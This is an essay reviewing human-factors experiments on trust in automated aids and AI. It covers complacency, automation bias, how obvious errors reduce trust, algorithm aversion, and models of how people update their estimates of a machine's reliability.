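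In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In all 11 blocks that followed, people whose automation changed in reliability caught significantly more failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80 percent. Detection stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still caught fewer failures than the other.

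The expected share of errors can't explain this difference. There was no significant difference in how well people caught the computer's failures between those whose computer missed 7 faults in 16 and those whose computer missed 2 in 16. The computer with changing reliability missed 4.5 in 16 on average, between the two constant levels, yet the people who used it did better than both constant groups.

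Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if they continue to encounter the device in the same way. Changing reliability would prevent a fixed view from forming. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the groups' expectations from how well each group detected failures.

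A second result from 1993 suggests that the constant group was not looking at the gauges enough. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who had nothing to do but watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, no matter how the reliability varied. If people with a steady machine had simply demanded stronger evidence, one might expect them to do so here too. But a drifting pointer is probably easy to see for someone staring at it, and expectations have little effect on the detection of obvious errors. Nobody recorded where participants looked, so the experiments can't show whether people failed to look at a gauge or glanced at it without taking in the reading.

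The design also gave people little sign of what they had missed. If neither the computer nor the participant detected a fault, the pointer returned to normal ten seconds after the fault began. Someone who was looking at the fuel tanks would have seen a green light throughout, and could easily have thought the computer had been working correctly.

These volunteers were not pilots, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. In the review's account, attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias.

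### A record of what people looked at

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came much closer to distinguishing the three ways of missing an error. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve, and the students could check it against the system's readings. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer log recorded which readings each student had opened.

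In the first experiment, 18 of the 56 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when something doesn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had looked at the readings without registering them.

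To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all of the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had shown.
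- One could report all of the contrary evidence, but had followed the aid anyway and could give no clear reason.

Of the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked. The students who missed it therefore seem to have differed from these students in what they took in, and only one clearly saw the evidence and dismissed it. Explaining away the evidence was rare in this task, perhaps because the students were well trained and the readings were hard to dispute. It could be much more common in the slide task, where the evidence is a fading memory of a photograph.

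The questions don't perfectly separate the two remaining possibilities. Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. They may not have registered the number and instead inferred their answer from the diagnosis. Or they may have seen the low number, doubted it, and later remembered a normal flow because it fitted their decision. Both accounts involve a kind of assimilation, but in the first it happens when the students read the gauge, and in the second when they remember it.

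Manzey and colleagues also varied the students' earlier experience with the aid. Of the 44 who had never seen it fail during the session, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. This fits the idea that people detect more failures once they expect them. However, nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final failure. In that condition, 6 of the 22 who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, and none of the 22 who had seen a failure did. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students significantly worse at detecting the failure, and among those who had never seen the aid fail, the ones with the longer run did slightly better. This is some evidence against a simple build-up of complacency, though the groups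 were small and an hour or two in a laboratory may not show what happens over a career.

### Drivers who trusted the car

A driving simulator experiment in Wisconsin related the detection of failures to trust. The researchers told 24 drivers that they were testing a fully self-driving car. The pedals did not work, but the researchers asked them to press the brake whenever the car seemed to be going too fast and the accelerator whenever it seemed to be going too slow. After several drives in which the car behaved correctly, it failed to stop at a stop sign.

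Most drivers pressed the brake before the car reached the line, but a few did so only after it had crossed. The late drivers had given the car higher trust ratings on average than the early ones (2.42 against 1.68). The researchers also used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with different patterns. In one group of eight drivers, five of them late, those who had used the brake least on earlier drives were the slowest to respond. The other 15 drivers showed no such relationship. How much drivers had pressed the accelerator was unrelated to their response in either group.

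The researchers treated infrequent braking as a sign of trust, but it could also mean that a driver was comfortable with higher speeds. Such a driver would take longer to feel that the car was approaching a stop sign too fast, however reliable they thought it was. The method also sorted drivers partly by their response times, which can make a relationship within a group of eight look stronger than it is. The trust ratings provide better evidence, but they come from very few drivers who responded late, and the researchers did not experimentally vary the drivers' trust.

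The experiment also can't show whether the late drivers had missed the stop sign, or had seen it and waited for the car to brake. Waiting may be reasonable in a car that has braked late but safely before. One driver didn't press the brake within the intersection but said afterwards that they had noticed the error, so a missing response doesn't prove that a person failed to detect a failure. The researchers left this driver out of the analysis because there was no response time to measure.

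### Do misses go unnoticed more than false alarms?

Some kinds of error can also be easier to notice than others. When a collision warning sounds and nothing is there, the noise draws attention to the error. When the system misses an approaching aircraft, no warning sounds, so the operator has to find the aircraft to notice the error. In the slide task, though, misses are probably easier to notice than false alarms.

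Researchers have long known that people respond differently to systems that tend to miss things and systems that tend to give false alarms, but it was unclear whether this was because one kind of error was easier to notice. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, examined this by having 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally conspicuous.

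Trust then fell by a similar amount with both kinds of unreliable aid. But people still acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and trusted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. The difference in behaviour therefore doesn't depend on one kind of error being easier to see. Because Jackson and colleagues matched the errors, their experiment doesn't show how much misses and false alarms differ in how easy they are to see on ordinary equipment.

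People with no bias would behave in much the same way. Suppose two detectors each make 20 errors on 200 slides, half of which contain a soldier. If all of the first detector's errors are false alarms, it shows "present" 120 times and is right on 100 of them, while its "absent" is always right. If all of the second detector's errors are misses, its "present" is always right, and its "absent" is right 100 times out of 120. Both detectors are 90 percent reliable, but a student should doubt the first only when it shows "present" and the second only when it shows "absent".

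A student who knows only the overall error rate will set the threshold in the wrong place. With a *d′* of 1.5, a student who expected 10 percent errors after every verdict would catch about 24 percent of the first detector's false alarms. A student who knew that one in six of its "present" verdicts was wrong, and that its "absent" verdicts were reliable, would catch about 37 percent.

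## Why obvious errors cost so much trust

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that obvious errors, such as missing a soldier standing in the open, can turn people against a machine that does the task better than they do.

### From a good opinion to distrust

The proposal comes from three studies that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, in which Cameron University students did the slide task. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, much as the 2002 error predictions would suggest. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

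In the first two studies, only one group of students relied on the aid appropriately. They received continuous feedback showing that the aid was outperforming them, and they could not see its individual decisions. Students who knew the aid was better but saw its decision on each slide tended to rely on it too little.

This reluctance could be strong in the earlier experiments, where students chose whether their own decisions or the aid's decisions on ten slides would earn them cafeteria coupons. In an experiment by Moes and colleagues, described in Dzindolet and colleagues' Army report, 67 percent of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had. In the report's other experiments, 81 percent of the students who learned that their aid was far superior still chose their own decisions.

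This choice would cost a student about 75 cents if the student made 60 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 30. With so little at stake, some students may just have preferred to be paid for their own work. When the researchers in one experiment asked students to justify their choice, 23 percent wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Distrust was therefore one reason students didn't rely on the aid, but most did not mention it.

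Dzindolet and colleagues explain the loss of trust as a sequence:

1. The student sees an easy slide, with the soldier in plain view.
2. The student answers with confidence.
3. The student assumes that the aid, which is supposed to be good at this, will agree.
4. The aid disagrees, and the student sees that it is wrong.
5. The student trusts the aid less.

The researchers measured what students thought of the aid at the beginning, and their trust and reliance after they had seen errors, but inferred the steps in between. To show that errors on easy slides caused the loss of trust, they would have had to compare students whose aid failed on easy slides with students whose aid failed only on hard ones.

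The studies also did not test how people interpret ambiguous events, which would have required asking students about each slide whether they thought the aid had been right. The students may have assumed the aid was right on every unclear slide and still distrusted it because of its errors on the clear ones.

### The only slides a student can mark

A student can also come to distrust a good detector without giving any error extra weight. Suppose 60 of the 200 slides are easy and 140 are hard. The student is right on 99 percent of the easy slides and 60 percent of the hard ones, while the detector is right on 90 percent of both.

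| Expected errors | 60 easy slides | 140 hard slides | All 200 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | about 1 | 56 | 57 |
| Detector | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Overall, the detector makes about a third as many errors as the student. But the student can mark only the easy slides with any confidence, and on those the detector makes six errors to the student's one. A student who treats the easy slides as a fair sample will conclude that the detector is weaker. They would be right about those slides, but they have no direct way to find out that the detector does better on the hard ones.

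Feedback about the total number of errors should correct this mistake, because the total includes the hard slides. It evidently did for the students who could not see the detector's decisions, but it worked less well for those who could. This difference is the best sign of contrast in the 2003 studies. If a student knows that the detector made 20 errors and the student made 57, learning which slides the detector got wrong shouldn't change whose decisions the student chooses for ten random slides. However, the students may have doubted the totals after watching the detector miss soldiers they had seen.

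### How far one error should lower trust

In other experiments, too, errors affected trust more than successes did. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people had automated help recognising images they had seen earlier. Over 40 trials, their trust changed more after the automation failed than after it succeeded. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same with an aid that diagnosed faults.

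This difference can arise without bias. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 95 percent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if they had checked 20 of its answers. One more correct answer should raise the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point, while one error should lower it by about 4.5 points. The error moves the estimate 19 times as far because the person thought it 19 times less likely than a correct answer. For someone who expects 75 percent just as firmly, an error should lower the estimate by about 3.6 points, three times as much as a success should raise it.

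A single error therefore lowers even an unbiased person's trust slightly more when expectations are high (4.5 points against 3.6). Contrast would have to produce a larger difference than that.

These sums treat all errors alike. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why people might not. In their model, people assume that whoever they are judging has a single level of ability in a subject, and that every problem has a level of difficulty. This is also how testing organisations score many exams, often with a formula such as

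chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

Suppose that a good student has an ability of 2 and a poor one an ability of 0, and that an easy problem has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of 2. The formula then gives these results:

| | Good student | Poor student | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 12% | Poor student, by a factor of about 6 |
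| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 88% | Poor student, by a factor of about 1.8 |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 88% | Good student, by a factor of about 1.1 |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 12% | Good student, by a factor of about 4 |

A teacher is therefore right to be more worried by a mistake on an easy problem. The same reasoning goes wrong with a machine if the problems that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the machine. If a good machine fails 10 percent of all problems and a poor one fails 30 percent, however hard the problems are for people, then any failure is three times as likely from the poor machine, and a failure on an easy problem is no stronger evidence of a poor machine than a failure on a hard one.

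Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake human projection. They represent it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. A person with a λ of 1 judges the AI exactly as if it found the same things hard as people do.

An obvious error can reduce trust more than a subtle one because people are surer that it was an error and because they may think it reveals more about the machine's ability. Dzindolet and colleagues' sequence includes both reasons, but the slide task cannot separate them because people can see an error clearly only when the slide is easy.

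### Easy and difficult targets

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments that made the comparison the 2003 studies lacked. People searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. People distrusted the aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on images that seemed easy to them. Misses and false alarms on easy trials damaged trust to a similar degree.

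These results support the middle of the sequence, since trust depended on which trials the aid got wrong. But the underestimate could also arise without contrast. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in 200 trials, all on the 60 easy ones. Someone who judges it only by the easy trials, because those are the ones they can check, will count 40 correct answers out of 60, or 67 percent, although the aid is right 90 percent of the time. If all 20 errors fall on hard trials instead, the same person will find none.

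An experiment on railway safety largely removed this problem by letting people see every error. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate an AI that supposedly detected people near railway tracks and marked them in red. Müller had actually placed the marks by hand. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated 48 sequences of ten images on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw each original image beside the marked version, so they could check whether the AI had missed anyone.

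In some sequences the AI missed people in plain sight, and in others it missed people who were hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Missing the hard-to-see people lowered the ratings by about 30 points, and missing those in plain sight lowered them by about 12 points more. Participants therefore held obvious errors more strongly against the AI, even when they could also find the subtle ones, but most of the loss came from missing someone at all. Some participants may still have overlooked a few of the less visible people, in which case the effect of obviousness alone would be even smaller.

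The position of the people in the images affected ratings more than anything else Müller varied. Participants were harsher when the AI missed someone in a more dangerous position relative to the tracks, although an instruction video had told them that the AI could not assess danger. Some of the apparent reaction to incompetence may therefore be a reaction to the harm that the error could have caused. The same may apply to the slide task, because it would also be alarming if a patrol's detector missed a soldier whom everyone could see.

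### ChatGPT on easy and hard mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux separated the two reasons more completely. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, against 67 percent for the average person, and it failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. That model is very weak by today's standards, but the experiment required only a machine whose errors did not follow the human pattern.

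The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, which was nearly right for its overall performance. But people misjudged where it would fail, giving it about a 90 percent chance on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, when its real success rate was about the same on both.

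They also gave ChatGPT exactly a 100 percent chance of being right in 43 percent of their estimates, compared with 14 percent of the estimates for people. Only 3 percent of participants did so for every problem they saw. Few people believed that ChatGPT was perfect, but many were certain that it would get a particular problem right. Such certainty fits the third step in Dzindolet and colleagues' sequence better than a general belief in perfect machines does. A person can expect many errors overall and still be astonished by an error on an easy problem.

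The researchers showed participants one answer from ChatGPT or a person and said whether it was correct. The problem came from either the easiest tenth or the hardest tenth. Before and after seeing this, participants estimated the chance of success on another problem, which was always hard. Because participants were told whether the answer was correct, any effect of difficulty had to come from what they inferred from the result.

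An error on an easy problem lowered expectations more than an error on a hard one. For ChatGPT, the difference was about 5 points, calculated by multiplying the researchers' estimate of the effect by the difference in difficulty. The difference was larger for successes. A correct answer to a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one.

These figures don't quite fit the idea that obvious errors are especially damaging to trust, since surprising successes had the larger effect. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may have thought failing an easy problem reveals little about performance on a hard one, which would have weakened the effect of easy failures. An experiment that asked about a problem of medium difficulty might find that easy failures have a bigger effect.

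It is harder to say whether the participants were biased. They had seen only one answer and could not have known that ChatGPT's errors did not match what people find difficult. Treating it like a person was a reasonable but wrong guess. Continuing to do so after seeing many answers would be a clearer mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones. Easy and hard problems had different colours, and participants learned after each choice whether the answer was correct. At the end, they chose the human or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

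The best choice was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55 percent of participants did this, but 34 percent gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73 percent made the best choice and 15 percent gave it every problem. Participants who gave the AI every problem accepted its failure on a third of the easy ones, presumably because its success on the hard ones impressed them more. This choice would lose them an average of only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, which may have made the mistake hard to notice.

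### Useless answers that look strange

Errors can also be obvious because no sensible person would make them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot for parents that sometimes answers a different question from the one it was asked. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back doesn't help, but a person might plausibly misunderstand the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is no less helpful, but it is a much stranger mistake.

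The researchers paired real conversations in which the chatbot Dewey had failed to answer the same question. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as more reasonable. About 450 current or expecting parents then read the more reasonable failures, and about 450 others read the stranger ones. The stranger answers lowered belief in Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the more reasonable ones did, and trust by 75 percent more. At the end, 49 percent of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of the second. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3 percent) and 6 in the second (1.3 percent) went on to use it.

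Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents who saw strange errors became too pessimistic. Arguably, strange errors are also often less dangerous. A parent who asks about car seats will notice at once if the answer is about baby food, but may not notice a plausible wrong answer about a medicine. If people lose the most trust over strange errors, they may come to prefer a chatbot whose errors are harder to catch.

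An obvious error may also affect what people expect of a system on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues think the carryover they found between grammar, travel and picture questions shows that users see the AI as a single agent and form one impression of it. If so, a user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" might expect worse travel advice from it. The carryover seems to have limits, though. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people used an AI's ability in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

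### When easy errors made little difference

An experiment with generated diagrams did not find the expected effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the rest. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and at the end saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

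They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. A successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, a person who doesn't mind risk does best to bid what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Each additional error lowered bids by about 1.5 cents, so seeing errors on easy diagrams rather than hard ones may have been no worse than seeing one more error. The estimate is not precise enough to rule out an effect about twice that size.

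Even the number of errors had surprisingly little effect on the bids. If participants had expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration, their bids would have dropped by 20 cents, from about 45 cents after one error to 25 after five. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions, so some may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's. Since four extra errors barely changed the bids, the bids may also fail to show the effect of errors being on easy tasks.

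Another measure in the experiment supports this explanation. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, before and after the task, and errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings more than errors on hard ones, by a small but statistically significant amount. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but people who followed AI more closely did not. The second group may have already known that AI can fail at simple things.

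Participants in this experiment also knew more about the machine's errors than those in the earlier ones. They were given the total and saw ten results sorted by difficulty, in either direction, so the pattern was easy to spot. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw only one result, and Madhavan and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves how often the aid failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine whose pattern of errors is unlike a human's if they can tell what the pattern is. For example, a user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can draw those by hand.

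A 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, cited by Anthis and colleagues, found a clearer effect on judgements of accuracy. People thought a predictive model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". These studies suggest that errors on easy tasks usually lower people's opinion of a machine. The evidence that this changes how much people will pay for its help is weaker.

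### Are machines forgiven less than people?

People may be harder on machines than on other people who make the same mistake. The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term "algorithm aversion". They found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, and judged it more harshly than they would a human adviser. In Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage study, people reacted similarly to the "expert" machine when its advice was right only 70 percent of the time.

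Rieger and colleagues (2023), however, found that although people trusted AI less than human experts throughout the study, their trust in both fell by a similar amount after a failure. It also recovered similarly when performance improved.

A researcher who measured trust only after an error could easily mistake lower initial trust in a machine for a larger loss of trust. Suppose trust in a human expert falls from 80 to 65 on some scale, and trust in an AI falls from 70 to 55. Both lost 15 points, and the AI is 10 points behind after the error only because it started 10 points behind. To show that people forgive machines less, an experimenter has to measure trust before and after the error and find a larger fall for the machine.

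In the mathematics experiment, an error on an easy problem lowered belief in ChatGPT by about 5 points more than an error on a hard one. For a person, the difference was about 11 points. The obviousness of an error therefore seems to have counted against people at least as much as against the machine. The human group was much smaller, and the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. But one would expect a larger figure for people, since the difficulty of a problem really is a good guide to a person's ability.

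These results do not directly contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, because people can lose the same amount of trust in two advisers and still abandon only one of them. Someone who follows only advisers they trust above 60 will drop the AI when their trust in it falls from 70 to 55, but will keep following the expert when that trust falls from 80 to 65. But the idea that people are especially intolerant of machine errors has less support than its popularity suggests.

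### When contrast should outweigh assimilation

Contrast should outweigh assimilation when the evidence of an error is clear, the person expected the machine to succeed on that occasion, and they can't think of an excuse for the machine.

Clear evidence matters most because assimilation depends on some doubt about whether the detector was right. Once a student is nearly sure that it was wrong, they only have to decide how much the error should count.

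People's expectations for the particular task seem to matter more than their expectations of the machine in general. Huber and colleagues found that people with high expectations of automation did not lose more trust after errors than others did. Those people may have expected some errors, but on difficult tasks, as most of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did. Near certainty that this machine will get this problem right should produce contrast. A belief that machines either work or are broken should add to it, since people would then take a single error they had thought impossible as proof that the whole machine is broken.

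An excuse can reduce the loss of trust even when the machine was clearly wrong. Müller's participants were more lenient when the AI had a reason for missing someone, such as the person being half hidden behind a signal post. Even a poor excuse can help. In Dzindolet and colleagues' third study, students who heard why the aid might err trusted it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

None of these experiments varied all three conditions at once, so it is unclear how much each contributes or whether one can make up for another. An experiment could do this by showing people the correct answer after an error, telling them beforehand how well the machine handles that kind of case, and giving only half of them an explanation. It would also have to compare the loss of trust with how much an unbiased person would lose, because a large loss can be justified if the machine has failed at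 something it should almost never get wrong.

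## How perceived competence and reliance affect each other

Someone who loses trust in an aid may keep using it, because how useful it seems also depends on how reliable they think their own judgement is.

### Better than oneself

Suppose a student thinks they are right on 80 percent of slides. If perceived utility alone determined reliance, the student would ignore a detector they believed to be 60 or 75 percent reliable but follow one they believed to be 90 percent reliable. Raising the detector's perceived reliability from 60 to 75 percent would not change this student's behavior, but it would lead a student who expects to be right on 65 percent of slides to start following the detector.

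Studies disagree about whether people rely more on better machines. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Riley and by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which people did, but they did not find this in their own slide experiment, and neither did Parasuraman and colleagues in their gauge-monitoring experiments. The results could differ because people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. If nearly everyone in a study thinks they are worse than every version of the machine, or better than every version, then all the versions should get about the same use. Because almost any result is easy to explain this way afterwards, a researcher testing the idea has to ask people for both judgments before they choose whether to rely on the machine.

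In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray asked participants running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant about their trust in its automation and their confidence in manual control. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed from time to time. How much they used the automation was related to how able they thought it was compared with themselves. They also rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. This is consistent with reliance depending on perceived utility, because an operator whose trust falls from 90 to 70 has no reason to switch if their confidence in manual control is only 60. Habit or the effort of switching would also make switching rare.

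People can misjudge both their own reliability and the machine's. Dzindolet and colleagues expect them to overestimate themselves, as people generally do when they judge their share of a joint product or how much they can finish in a given time. People also tend to overestimate an unfamiliar machine, and the two errors can cancel out. Suppose a student is right on 70 percent of slides but believes they are right on 80 percent, and uses a detector that is 90 percent reliable but that they believe is 93 percent reliable. The student will correctly prefer the detector. If a few obvious errors then lower its perceived reliability to 75 percent, the student's overestimate of themselves will start to do harm, because they will switch to their own worse judgement.

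### Seeing the aid's answer first or last

In the version of the slide task that showed the detector's verdict first, students erred on 27 percent of the slides the detector got wrong and 13 percent of those it got right. A student who copied every verdict would have erred on every slide the detector got wrong and none of the others, so the students often examined the slides themselves.

We can estimate roughly how much they copied. Suppose students copied the verdict on a share *k* of the slides and judged the rest for themselves, with an error rate of *e*. Then

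*k* + (1 − *k*)*e* = 0.27 and (1 − *k*)*e* = 0.13,

which gives a *k* of 0.14 and an *e* of about 0.15. The results are therefore what we would see if students had copied the detector on one slide in seven. The true share may be lower if the students and the detector tended to err on the same slides.

Students working alone made errors 15 percent of the time, so copying at random from a detector that was right 75 percent of the time would have made them less accurate, while copying from one that was right 90 percent of the time would have made them slightly more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded, however, that the detector's reliability did not affect how much students relied on its verdicts. The students had heard the reliability figure early in the session, and the researchers suggest that feedback after every slide might have made it matter more.

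In the version where students answered before seeing the detector's verdict, 81 percent of those who knew the detector was far superior still chose to be paid for their own decisions. The same student could easily show both this fault and its apparent opposite, copying an occasional verdict when unsure but not wanting to hand over ten decisions at a time.

The students' written reasons suggest that many were not deciding on reliability alone. In one experiment, some students learned that their aid had made about as many errors as they had, and 71 percent of them explained that relying on it would not earn them more. Relying on themselves would not earn them more either, and Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that these students liked to feel in control. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves, and one wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed more "fair". About 44 percent of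 students with a human aid gave such a moral reason, compared with 17 percent of those with an automated one. A student with such a reason might refuse the detector's help even while accepting that it was better.

### How long a first expectation affects use

Mayer and colleagues followed the effect of expectations over time in two experiments where checking the aid had a downside. In their tractor simulation, students used the arrow keys to keep a moving square inside a box while a warning system monitored a field for obstacles. They could check the field themselves by holding down the space bar, but this disabled the arrow keys. Over half an hour, the system made 12 errors in 120 events.

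The five students who had heard a favourable description of the system looked at the field 2.2 times on average. The five who had heard that it was a prototype looked 30.6 times, and the difference lasted the whole half hour, through both errors and successes. However, the researchers left out two students who looked far more often than anyone else, one of whom had heard the favourable description. Including that student could have raised the average of such a small group a great deal.

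The next experiment was larger, with 60 students and 60 older adults, whose average age was 71. They ran a simulated warehouse, where they matched package labels and sent off trucks when an automated system signalled that a truck was full. They could hold down a key to look inside the truck, but this hid the labels. The system was correct for 90 percent of the trucks in the first three 20-minute blocks and 60 percent in the last. Its errors were all false alarms for half of the participants and all misses for the rest.

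In the first block, students who had heard the favourable description depended on the system for 58 percent of the trucks, compared with about 41 percent for those who had heard the unfavourable one. Among older adults, the difference was less than five percentage points and could be due to chance. A third group of students, who had heard that the system was very reliable but could make errors, depended on it for only 35 percent, although they expected about as much of it as the favourable group did. Mayer and colleagues think these students recognised errors better because they knew what to look for. Another possibility is that hearing about errors made checking seem like part of the job.

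From the second block on, the descriptions no longer had a statistically significant effect in either age group. Mayer and colleagues conclude that expectation can survive some errors and successes but fades with experience. The student data support this only weakly. In the second block, students with high expectations went along with 62 percent of the system's alarms, compared with 47 percent for students with low expectations. In the third, the figures were 58 and 48 percent. With 20 people in each group and wide variation between individuals, we can't tell whether the effect disappeared or only shrank.

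Experience with the alarms clearly came to matter more over time. Students whose system gave false alarms followed 47 percent of its alarms in the first block and 35 percent in the third, while those whose alarms were always right followed about 70 percent throughout. No such difference developed in how much students trusted the system's silence, although silence was a perfect guide for only one group. An alarm's reliability is easier to learn than that of silence, because an alarm prompts a person to look.

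The scoring also gave students a reason to check the truck even if they expected few false alarms. A student earned 10 points for matching a label and 100 for sending off a full truck, but lost 200 for sending one too early. Obeying a false alarm therefore left a student 300 points worse off than waiting. A student who thought one alarm in ten was false could expect to save an average of 30 points per alarm by looking inside before sending the truck, and one who thought it was one in 20 could expect to save 15. A quick look probably meant missing one label at most, or 10 points, so both students should have checked, despite their different opinions of the system.

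### How quickly people revise their estimates

The warehouse experiment recorded what people did, but not what they believed from one event to the next. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships into six types with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the adviser's next recommendation would be right. The experiments therefore measured how fast people learn when they can see every error.

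In one experiment, the adviser's reliability switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships, without warning. In the other, it was 90 percent for the first 40 ships, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for the next 40, and then returned to 90. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true figure and did not fully reach it. A period of low reliability also reduced later estimates. The slider reset to 50 before each estimate, which may have kept some answers too close to the middle.

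Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared models of how people might have arrived at such estimates, using data from 240 students in these two experiments and a related one. One model assumes that the adviser has a fixed reliability and gives every past outcome equal weight. Another, the delta rule, gives recent outcomes more weight:

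new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a student's estimate has settled at 95 percent when the adviser's reliability drops to 55. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate will on average close half of the gap after about 14 ships and reach 60 percent after 40. Suppose another student gives all outcomes equal weight, started with an estimate of 95 percent held as firmly as if it came from 20 outcomes, and saw 40 outcomes consistent with it before the drop. After 40 ships at the lower reliability, this student's estimate would on average still be 79 percent.

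The model that fitted best in seven of the eight groups of students combines a slow delta rule with a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but reports the fast one whenever the two differ by more than some threshold. Suppose the learning rates are 0.05 and 0.3, the threshold is 20 points, and a student's two estimates are both 90 percent. A single error lowers the slow estimate to 85.5 and the fast one to 63, a gap of more than 20 points, so the student reports 63. One correct recommendation then brings the estimates to about 86 and 74, and the student goes back to reporting the slow one, 86. The student would seem to lose faith in the adviser after an error and regain nearly all of it after one correct recommendation. A researcher who asked for an estimate just after the error would therefore overestimate its lasting effect.

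No single learning speed describes every student. For 83 percent of the students, one model was clearly better than the others. Depending on the group, one of the two delta-rule models was best for 26 to 61 percent of these students, and a model with no learning was best for 7 to 47 percent. The model with equal weights was best for at most 9 percent in any group.

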